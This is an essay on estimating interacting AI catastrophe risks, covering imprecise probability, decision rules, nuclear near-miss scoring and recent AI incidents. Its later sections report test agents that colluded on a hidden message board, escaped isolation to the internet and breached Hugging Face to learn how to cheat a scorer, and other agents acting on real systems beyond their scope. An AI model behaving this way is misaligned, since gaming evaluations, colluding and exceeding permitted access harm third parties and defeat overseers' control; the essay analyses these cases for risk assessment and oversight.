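These figures concern T, the total chance of catastrophe. For r11, the trials are compound exposures, the periods in which both hazards were present, whether or not harm followed. With no compound exposures, the interval for r11 is [0, 1]. If the overlap is 0.05 and a government tolerates a 1 percent risk per decade, r11 can be at most 0.15. Lowering the upper probability of r11 to 0.15 would take 6 compound exposures without a catastrophe if s = 1, 12 if s = 2, and 57 if s = 10.

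### Belief inertia

The model can learn because it fixes s, which excludes any prior that would take thousands of observations to shift. Someone who claims complete ignorance about r11 has no obvious grounds for excluding such priors. But if the set contains every prior, the interval for r11 never narrows, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates the problem with a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. If the set started with every prior, the probability of heads on the next flip could still be anything between 0 and 1. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends credal sets, had mentioned a possible repair, which was to drop the priors with extreme expected values and those that rule out some range of biases in advance. Vallinder proves that this repair fails because every value inside the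 initial limits remains possible after any amount of data.

The same thing would happen with r11. Suppose the set contains only priors with an expected r11 between 0.1 and 0.9, and 1,000 compound exposures then pass without a catastrophe. A prior with an expected value of 0.6 and a strength of 5,000 now gives 3,000/6,000, or 0.5. Stronger priors can give values arbitrarily close to 0.9. Enough data would eventually shift the estimate from any one prior, but at any given time the estimates from some priors in the set have hardly changed.

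Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible again if the set is limited to beta priors (the family used above) in which neither parameter is more than m times the other. This seems to be a slip. The parameters are st and s(1 − t), so bounding their ratio limits only the expected value t and leaves the stubborn priors in the set. Putting a maximum on s does solve the problem.

Joyce accepts inertia in cases like the coin. He thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also does not know how the flips should change their opinion. Walley considered complete ignorance a rather trivial state, and recommended priors that only come close to it. Vallinder replies that the problem is much more general. If a rational person's set must contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, the starting set will be maximally imprecise about almost everything, and will stay that way on each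 question until the evidence logically settles it.

One way around this is to discard priors that gave the observed data too low a probability. Suppose the set contains one prior for each exact value of r11 and the cut-off is 5 percent. After ten clean exposures, only values up to 0.26 remain, which is the conventional 95 percent limit. But the result depends on whether the analyst updates on all the data at once or after each exposure. If r11 were 0.5, ten clean exposures would have a probability of about 0.001, so an analyst who updated once on all ten would discard that value. Updating after each exposure would keep it, because each clean exposure would have a probability of 0.5, which is above the cut-off. Vallinder also warns that the rule can make the order of the evidence matter and may leave the set empty.

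Other ways to avoid inertia are to give the priors different weights or to let people choose their own starting sets. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* notes that the ways out of inertia seem to go beyond the evidence too. It describes the resulting dilemma, which Vallinder and Roger White press against people who adopt credal sets in order to believe only what the evidence supports. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, responds that a large class of credal sets does not have the problem.

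This dilemma is less serious for a risk analyst than for a philosopher of evidence. An analyst can set a maximum for s, state it, and show how the answer changes with it. The maximum is still an assumption about how quickly to learn, and people who disagree about it will draw different conclusions from the same exposures.

### When even a fixed strength is not enough

A fixed s does not guarantee learning if the observations are indirect. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) studies credal sets that, like those in the imprecise Dirichlet model, start with an interval of [0, 1] for a quantity but do not express ignorance about everything. It proves that the interval stays at [0, 1] if the observed data have positive probability at every possible value of the unknown.

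Their example is a medical test that sometimes gives wrong results. An analyst who starts with such a set of priors and tests people to estimate what share of a population is ill will learn nothing from any number of tests, even if the error rate is tiny, because the set contains priors that put nearly all their weight next to 0 or 1. One negative result from a perfect test would rule out the possibility that everyone is ill, but a negative result from an imperfect test could be a mistake.

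Even if r11 were 1, a decade without a catastrophe would have a probability of at least 0.899 in the running example, because the hazards coincide in at most one decade in ten. A record of decades without a catastrophe therefore leaves the interval for r11 at [0, 1], although it narrows the interval for T.

Compound exposures would help only if observers could be sure that both hazards were present. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the agents in a supposed exposure were not misaligned. Six such exposures without a catastrophe would be very unlikely if r11 were 1, but not impossible, so they would not rule out the most extreme priors in the set. The count of 6 exposures given above assumes no such errors.

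Piatti and colleagues conclude that analysts should start with somewhat stronger beliefs. For example, limiting the expected value of r11 to between 0.01 and 0.99 would remove the priors that prevent learning, if s is also fixed. But the analyst would have to defend those limits without data.

### Dilation

In the running example, the probability of a major conflict, P(B), is exactly 0.20. Suppose an analyst learns that misaligned agents are working on a large scale. The probability of conflict becomes π/0.10, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If she learns instead that there are no such agents, it becomes (0.20 − π)/0.90, which lies between about 0.11 and 0.22. Whichever she learns, the precise 0.20 widens into a range that contains it. This effect is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it systematically in 1993.

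Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a final decision. Suppose an unexpected war causes a loss of 1 unit, while preparing for war makes the loss 0.3 whether or not war comes. A government that judges each option by its worst expected loss would not prepare, because the worst expected loss from not preparing is 0.20, which is less than 0.3. Learning that misaligned agents were present would raise that figure to 1, and the government would prepare. Learning that they were absent would raise it only to 0.22, and the government would still not prepare.

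Before the government learns whether A is present, the plan of preparing only if it is has a worst expected loss of 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.20 = 0.23, which occurs when the hazards never coincide. Never preparing has a worst expected loss of only 0.20. The government would therefore accept up to 0.03 in additional expected loss to avoid learning whether A is present, even though the information is relevant and free.

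White's best-known objection uses a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether the claim is true paints over the coin's markings, then writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. The coin lands with "true" on top. The probability that it landed heads is now the probability that the claim is true, so it has gone from 0.5 to anything between 0 and 1. The same would have happened if "false" had landed on top. White argues that if you know before the toss what your opinion will be after it, you should already hold that opinion.

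Defenders of credal sets, including Joyce, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, reply that the whole set represents belief and the interval only summarizes it. They stress that the sets after "true" and after "false" are different, even though their intervals for heads are the same. Each distribution in the set also satisfies the usual rule that today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible ones. In the running example, if the hazards never coincide, the probability of conflict falls to 0 when A is present and rises to 0.222 when it is absent, and 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.222 is 0.20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a group whose members agree about heads but disagree about the claim. Their opinions spread out when the coin lands, even though none of them has reasoned badly.

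Dilation also requires that the two events might be related. If the analyst knew that A and B were independent, π would be 0.02 and the probability of conflict would stay at 0.20 whatever she learned about A. In the running example, she does not know this. The presence of misaligned agents might be a sign of an intense AI race, and so of a coming war, or it might not. It seems right that learning of their presence should make a forecast that had averaged over those possibilities less precise.

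This reply makes dilation less strange, but it does not restore the value of free information for someone who decides by the worst case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele argue that the Bayesian result still partly holds for credal sets.

### The case for a single prior

A precise Bayesian avoids these difficulties, because a single prior lets them update on any evidence and rank any set of options by expected loss. With a uniform prior on r11, for example, the expected value is 0.5 before any compound exposures and 1/8 after six clean ones. Every exposure changes the estimate, and free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

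Precise Bayesians can also express how much evidence they have. Two analysts may both expect an r11 of 0.5, one with a prior of strength 2 and the other with a prior of strength 100. A single clean exposure lowers the first analyst's estimate to 0.33 and the second's only to 0.495. A government can use this difference to judge which estimate further research is likely to change. The difference does not by itself justify preferring known odds in Ellsberg's problem, so a precise Bayesian has to explain that preference in some other way or call it a mistake.

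The philosopher Adam Elga made the best-known argument that imprecise probabilities guide action badly in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. If your probability for heads is the whole interval from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so rejecting each seems permissible. But then it is permissible to reject both and give up a certain $5. A precise Bayesian would never do that, because the two expected values add up to $5, so at least one of them must be positive.

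Elga claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid rejecting both bets. Jake Chandler found a kind of rule that does, as did Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit the rejection and point out that rules forbidding it have awkward results in other problems. Another objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Elga's argument would apply equally to anyone who thinks some goods cannot be compared.

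Elga's argument therefore does not refute credal sets, but it does show that their users need to plan sequences of decisions with care.

### What the prior contributes

A single prior always gives an answer, but the answer may come from the prior rather than the data, and this is unavoidable when the data do not identify the quantity. For example, the posterior keeps the shape of the prior along the ridge of combinations of π and r11 that give the same T, however long the clean record is. Joseph Kadane and Paul Gustafson are among the statisticians who have studied Bayesian inference in models with unidentified quantities.

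Suppose two analysts both consider every overlap between 0 and 0.10 equally likely. The first considers every r11 between 0 and 1 equally likely. The second gives equal probability to each factor of ten in r11 between 0.001 and 1. They then learn from some record that T is exactly 0.01.

| | First analyst, before | First, after | Second analyst, before | Second, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of r11 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
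| Chance that r11 is above 0.33 | 67% | 42% | 16% | 17% |

Learning T brings the two analysts closer, because it rules out any r11 below 0.09. But their probabilities that r11 is above 0.33 still differ by a factor of more than two, and they can learn nothing more from T. Each has a precise posterior that looks like the product of unlimited data. A credal set containing only these two priors would give a range of 17 to 42 percent for this probability, which makes the remaining disagreement visible. Adding more priors could widen the range.

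Precise Bayesians can respond by publishing results for several priors. In practice, this is close to using a credal set, except that they still choose one prior when they have to act.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

Some critics would use neither a single prior nor a set of priors. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They reason that forecasters have no class of similar past events to count and no established theory for calculating the risk, so they can rely only on personal judgement. They add that nobody can check this judgement, because a good record on ordinary questions does not establish skill at forecasting rare catastrophes. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

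This criticism is strong against a single figure for r11, which depends heavily on the prior, but weaker against bounds. The upper limit of 0.101 on T follows from the marginal probabilities and the separate response probabilities, without any forecast of how the hazards interact. However, those inputs are open to the same criticism.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce better numbers. It cites terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government requires insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. One recent scenario describes a car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium in the bomb and the wind direction. For AI, one team would write equally detailed catastrophe scenarios, and independent underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. The two groups would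 repeat this regularly.

Carpenter and colleagues agree with the critics about much of the difficulty. They consider AI harder than most areas of risk because nobody has thought of many of the possible catastrophes, and they do not claim that their process would remove this ambiguity. The process could help with interactions if some scenarios combined two hazards, since an underwriter would then have to say how a war would change an incident with misaligned agents. But the underwriters' estimates of r11 would still be judgements, and nobody could check them against a record of losses.

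Another reply is that a government can't avoid taking a position on the size of the risk. If it declines a safeguard that would halve the risk only because of the safeguard's cost, it is acting as if the risk were below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments have other reasons for their choices, such as fairness or freedom to innovate. They do, but a government still has to weigh those reasons against a danger of some size.

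### Decision rules for a range

Suppose adding a second hazard never makes a catastrophe less likely, so T lies between 0.003 and 0.101. A safeguard would halve T and costs as much as a 0.01 chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is T without the safeguard and T/2 + 0.01 with it, so the safeguard is worth buying if T is above 0.02.

| | Loss if T = 0.003 | Loss if T = 0.101 | Largest regret |
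|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.0030 | 0.1010 | 0.0405 |
| Safeguard | 0.0115 | 0.0605 | 0.0085 |

Minimising the worst-case expected loss favours the safeguard, because the worst case is 0.0605 with it and 0.1010 without it. Minimax regret minimises the largest excess in expected loss over the best option at the same T. That excess is at most 0.0085 with the safeguard, when T is 0.003, and 0.0405 without it, when T is 0.101, so this rule also favours the safeguard. Maximality rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. The safeguard is better when T is 0.101 but worse when T is 0.003, so maximality permits either option.

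The agreement between the first two rules depends on the price.

| Cost of the safeguard | Worst-case loss | Minimax regret | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0015 | buy | buy | buy |
| 0.0015 to 0.026 | buy | buy | either |
| 0.026 to 0.0505 | buy | decline | either |
| Above 0.0505 | decline | decline | decline |

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is very low would lead to something like the first row.

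The worst-case rule assumes that only the upper end of the range matters, however implausible it is. It would also reject the safeguard if critics suggested, without evidence, that the safeguard might itself cause a catastrophe with a probability of up to 0.05, because the safeguard's worst case would then rise to 0.1105.

Minimax regret gives some weight to both ends of the range, but it assumes that the list of options is complete. Adding a third option can change the best available result at some values of T and so reverse the rule's ranking of the first two.

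Maximality assumes that an analysis may properly end without a recommendation and leave the choice to other considerations. It also needs a way to avoid Elga's problem. Suppose the government is offered the safeguard, and later a deregulation that saves 0.015 but adds back exactly the risk that the safeguard removes. Accepting both would leave T unchanged and save 0.005. Maximality permits rejecting both if the offers are judged one at a time, because either could be a gain or a loss. But it forbids rejecting both if they are judged as a package, because accepting both is better at every value of T.

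A precise Bayesian needs none of these rules but does need a prior, and the choice of prior can change the decision. Suppose π is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. If r11 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.02 to 1, the expected value of T is 0.028 and the safeguard is worth buying. If r11 is instead spread evenly over the same range on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is equally likely, the expected value of T is 0.015 and the safeguard is not worth buying.

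The choice of rule stops mattering once the whole range is on one side of 0.02. If P(B given A) were at most 0.4 and r11 at most 0.2, T could not exceed 0.0108. A decision-maker would then decline the safeguard under all three rules, and under any precise prior within those limits.

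## What can near-misses reveal?

Any evidence about r11 must come from compound exposures, periods when both hazards were present. Most of the useful evidence will come from near-misses, events that went partway to a serious accident before a barrier or luck stopped them. Near-misses are far more common than accidents, and the nuclear industry has scored them for more than forty years.

### How nuclear engineers score a near-miss

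The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts work out how close an event came:

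1. Plants have to report failures of safety equipment and certain emergency shutdowns. Reviewers check each report against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and set about 85 percent aside.
2. An analyst examines the rest with quick calculations that err on the side of danger. This is often enough to rule an event out.
3. For the events that remain, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant and edits it to match what happened. Equipment that failed now has a failure probability of 1. The rest keeps its usual probability of failing, even if it worked on the day.
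4. The model gives a probability of core damage. The analyst allows for repairs the crew could have made in time, tests the main uncertainties and sends the result for review, including to the plant's operator.

If the event began with a shutdown or a loss of power, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was out of order without any such trigger, the score is how much this raised the probability of core damage. A score of at least one in a million usually makes an event a precursor, and a score of at least one in a thousand makes it a significant precursor.

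On 22 March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around a wall seal and accidentally set fire to the electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators shut it down by hand and cooled it with pumps that normally do other jobs. The Commission's analysts scored the event at 0.4, meaning they estimated a 40% chance of core damage.

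The number of near-misses is a poor measure of danger because most have tiny risk scores. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, and an inspection found one more. There were 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk.

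The sum of the scores can also be misleading. Suppose an accident requires two independent barriers to fail, each with probability 0.1, and both are tested 1,000 times. On average, there will be 10 accidents, 90 near-misses in which only the first barrier fails, and 90 in which only the second fails. Each near-miss scores 0.1, so the scores add up to 18, nearly twice the number of accidents. The sum is too high because it counts the same potential accidents twice, once through the near-misses at each barrier.

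The program also looks for windowed events, in which two pieces of equipment are unavailable at the same time. In one of the Commission's examples, two pumps from different systems are each unavailable for three months, and the two periods overlap by six weeks. The analyst scores the six weeks when both pumps are out separately from the remaining time. In a real case from May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the parallel cooling line was out for maintenance, which left the plant without either line for four minutes.

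The six weeks are a small-scale version of the overlap π, taken here from records. The search misses some overlaps because analysts look back no more than a year and plants don't usually have to report the failure of one line in a multi-line system. The danger during the overlap, which corresponds to r11, still comes from the plant model.

### What if the barriers are not independent?

Suppose again that two barriers each fail with probability 0.1, and that one of them has just failed. The near-miss's score is the chance that the other fails too, which is 0.1 if the barriers are independent. Without assuming independence, the Fréchet bounds allow any score from 0 to 1, so the same near-miss could have posed no danger or been almost certain to end in catastrophe.

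Nuclear models include common-cause parameters to account for single events that disable several components, and some precursors show why these parameters are needed. In November 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps, which cool the reactor if the main water supply fails. Testing one pump at a time would not have revealed that a single leak could disable all of them.

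Vicki Bier, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has worked on how to learn about dependence from near-misses. In *An Application of Copulas to Accident Precursor Analysis* (1998), Yi and Bier consider a safety system whose chance of failing is uncertain both in normal conditions and in an accident. The two chances are probably related, but nobody knows how closely. If analysts treat them as unrelated, they learn nothing about accidents from routine tests, but if they treat them as identical, they overestimate what those tests show about accidents. Yi and Bier use a copula to build a prior between these extremes, which analysts can then update with data on precursors.

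A simpler prior shows what the near-misses contribute. Suppose routine tests have established that a barrier fails 10 percent of the time. When another barrier has already failed, this one's failure rate may still be 10 percent, or it may be different, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table gives the barrier's expected failure rate after another has failed, for analysts with different opinions about whether the test result still applies.

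| Initial probability that the test result carries over | No near-misses | After 1 in which the barrier held | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Ten near-misses nearly end the disagreement between these analysts, while more routine tests would not reduce it at all. This inference is valid only if the record includes every case in which the other barrier failed, accidents as well as near-misses. The last barrier holds in every near-miss, so a list of near-misses alone could not show how weak that barrier was.

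### Counting clean compound exposures

The formula for a record without catastrophes also gives a 95 percent upper limit on r11 when we count compound exposures instead of decades. The last column shows the highest T that this limit allows in the running example, whatever the overlap.

| Compound exposures without a catastrophe | Upper limit on r11 | Highest T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.101 |
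| 10 | 26% | 0.027 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.007 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.004 |

For a government that tolerates a 1 percent risk per decade, 32 clean exposures would be enough, because they would bring r11 below 0.09. But the hazards coincide in at most one decade in ten, so 32 exposures would take at least 320 decades on average, longer than the 299 clean decades it would take to establish the same thing from T alone. To learn faster, researchers have to use exposures that are shorter, smaller or milder than the ones they care about, and the limits in the table may not apply to those.

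Length is the easiest difference to adjust for. Suppose that when misaligned agents and a major war coincide, they typically overlap for about two years, and the risk is spread evenly over that time. A week-long crisis then counts as about a hundredth of an exposure. Three hundred such crises without a catastrophe count as three exposures, so the limit on r11 is 63 percent, instead of the 1 percent we would get by counting each crisis as a full exposure.

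Severity is harder to account for, because nobody knows in advance which exposures are dangerous. If only one in ten is severe enough to end in catastrophe, 50 exposures without a catastrophe limit the average risk to at most 5.8 percent. But the risk in a severe exposure, which is what matters to a government in a severe crisis, could be as high as 58 percent.

The limits also assume independent outcomes. If the 50 exposures came from five crises, and all the exposures in each crisis had the same outcome, there would be only five independent observations and the limit would be 45 percent. This problem is worse than usual with AI because thousands of agents can be copies of one model with the same weaknesses.

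### Nuclear close calls

Close calls with nuclear weapons show that even a well-known record may contain few comparable cases. A false warning of attack is one hazard, and an acute crisis between nuclear powers is another. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced similar warnings. Neither incident happened during an acute confrontation between the superpowers.

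At least two false warnings came at much worse moments. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, American radar operators briefly reported a missile launch from Cuba. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction.

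Two false warnings during crises that did not lead to nuclear war put an upper limit of 78 percent on the chance that such a warning would, which is a very weak limit. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, describes 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Treating all 13 as comparable would lower the limit to 21 percent, but they are not comparable because they include a mix of false alarms, crises and military exercises.

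People also disagree about what such a record means. Some see evidence of danger, because the world keeps coming close to war, while others see evidence that the barriers hold, because war has never followed. Both can be right, since the expected number of catastrophes is the number of alarms multiplied by the chance that the barriers fail. A near-miss is a reason to raise the estimated number of alarms and lower the estimated chance of failure.

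Which effect is larger depends on what the analyst was unsure about. Suppose five false alarms happen in a decade and none leads to war. One analyst was confident that the barriers fail 10 percent of the time, but had expected only one alarm per decade and gave that guess the weight of one decade of observations. Another knew there would be about five alarms, but was unsure of the 10 percent figure and gave it the weight of ten observations.

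| | Expected wars per decade before | After five near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure how often alarms happen | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Unsure how well the barriers work | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The near-misses raise the first analyst's estimate of the risk and lower the second's, so the two estimates end up close together. The dispute over nuclear close calls is mostly about the barriers. Petrov later suggested that other officers on the rota might have passed the warning on. If so, escalation was prevented that night partly by the duty schedule, and his decision is weak evidence about what would happen at the next false alarm. But his superiors might also have doubted a warning that ground radar did not confirm.

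Experiments suggest that people are too quick to treat near-misses as reassuring. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported several in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one, people judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

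In another experiment, participants operated a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on despite a forecast of a severe storm. They all knew that a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who also knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that the earlier escapes made the storm feel less dangerous even though the odds were the same.

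Participants could reasonably treat several safe drives as evidence that 40 percent is too high if the figure were a rough estimate, as any figure for r11 would be, but the experiment presented it as known. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that near-misses can also make people more careful. The effect depends on whether people see the near-miss as a disaster that almost happened or as one that did not happen.

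The nuclear industry once took a near-miss as reassurance, and a serious accident followed. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the reactor came to no serious harm. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for scoring near-misses guards against this mistake by assuming that equipment that happened to work still had its usual chance of failing.

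### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured hacking ability and that the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks had no known solution, and agents stuck on them managed to exchange messages, reached the internet and began looking for ways to cheat.

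Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been seeking information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. They obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports that agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

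This incident was an accident for Hugging Face but only a near-miss in terms of catastrophe. The table lists what might have stopped it and what happened in each case.

| Possible barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed |
| Safeguards used in public products | Not in use for these tests |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests |
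| Staff who noticed early signs | Saw some in late May, but the leaders handling the July response did not know their significance |
| The agents' own objections | Some refused to take part, but many joined despite doubts |
| Hugging Face's security team | Detected the intrusion and responded |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Led to the discovery on 19 July, after the breach |
| The end of the test runs | Removed many of the attackers, including the main coordinators |

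The attack had fallen off sharply by 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to the number of runs that had ended and to the agents' failure to find anything useful for cheating. Neither was a safeguard. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, which is reassuring about the damage but does not show that the safeguards worked. Agents with longer runs or a more destructive aim might have gone further.

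OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several earlier signs. In early July, after agent activity caused an outage, staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. This resembles the pattern in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, but staff may simply have lacked information. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response did not know about the message board, so they could not have misjudged what it meant.

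OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company has been improving its monitors with hindsight, so the estimate probably overstates what they would have caught in July. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. Both results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal.

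Nobody can yet score the incident the way Browns Ferry was scored. Doing so would require a model of what the agents could have done next, with a failure probability for every remaining barrier. The model would also have to account for dependence between barriers, because running a test outside the normal safeguards removed several of them at once.

The incident involved 1,200 agents, but it is better treated as one exposure than as 1,200. The agents' behaviour was far from independent, since more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the message board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in. It was also not a compound exposure, because it did not happen during a great-power war. It is therefore more informative about r10, the danger from misaligned agents alone, than about r11.

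### Bouke's audit of 22 incidents

Other AI developers disclosed incidents in the same months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form but found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect the incident until late September.

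Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incidents made public between January 2025 and September 2026. Twelve happened in evaluations and only one in ordinary use. The audit divides the chance that an agent escapes its limits at a given step into two factors:

**e = a × b.**

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its permitted scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed, which Bouke calls the boundary yield. For example, a is higher if the agent tends to try opening forbidden files, and b is higher if those files have no password.

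In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent had some effect outside its permitted scope. The other two were designed experiments that kept any effect inside the test environment. In 19 incidents, agents had a route to the internet from a place that was meant to be closed off. We can't take 20/22 as an estimate of b, because developers mostly write reports after something has gone wrong, so attempts that a boundary stopped seldom appear. The reports don't give the number of blocked attempts or the total number of attempts, and nobody can estimate a or b without them.

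The missing numbers would distinguish very different situations. Both rows below produce 20 escapes per thousand steps.

| | a | b | Blocked attempts | Escapes | Escapes if the boundary fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless agent, strong boundary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Cautious agent, open boundary | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If a war led people to neglect security, the reckless agent would become ten times as dangerous, but the cautious agent would be no more dangerous than before because its boundary already lets everything through. Readers cannot tell which case applies from an incident report that mentions only the escapes.

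With both factors known, an analyst could even calculate an interaction contrast. Suppose hazard A raises the agent's chance of making an attempt from a0 to a1, and hazard B raises the boundary yield from b0 to b1. The contrast in the chance of escape is then

a1b1 − a1b0 − a0b1 + a0b0 = **(a1 − a0)(b1 − b0).**

If a rises from 0.02 to 0.20 and b from 0.10 to 1, the contrast is 0.18 × 0.90, or 0.162 per step. Each hazard alone would raise the chance of escape from 0.002 to 0.02, but the two together would raise it to 0.20. The calculation assumes that each hazard changes only one factor. Bouke warns that the factors can't be cleanly separated, because what an agent attempts depends on what the environment offers and on which earlier attempts the environment blocked. An escape is also far less severe than a catastrophe, so this contrast is not the one for r11.

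Some tests already record what the incident reports leave out. In one that Bouke cites, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92 percent) and succeeded in 3 of those 23 (about 13 percent). But only 23 of the 102 agent evaluations in the audit distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 11 do so in a scored record. Factorial tests can also vary the agent's motives and the boundary separately.

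Totals can also turn an anecdote into a measurement. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 test tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The ratio supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks helped to drive the incident, though it compares tasks rather than individual attempts.

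Agents can also stop on their own, which is a barrier separate from isolation and monitoring. Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times during outside testing, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so failed, and it tried seven more times. A reader who didn't know about those further attempts would have counted the model as one that refused to stop. Thirteen reports state that the agent carried on, and five do not mention stopping.

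The audit has limits too. One person made the first reading of every report, and a second reader agreed in only 55 percent of cases about whether the task was possible within the agent's permitted scope. Nearly all the disagreements were between a definite answer and "unknown", which suggests that the reports are vague.

### Which near-misses go unreported?

Nuclear plants have to report many failures that harm nobody, but the AI rules in force in 2026 required much less. *California SB 53*, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed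 to elicit such behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically.

At a hearing in August, a California official confirmed that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the official's agency added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring a report only when an incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, because regulators often need the report to tell whether it did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked for the law to be broadened to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

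The EU AI Act gives near-misses a small role, as background in reports on serious incidents. These reports must include patterns that seem connected to the incident, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists near-miss data as an example. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

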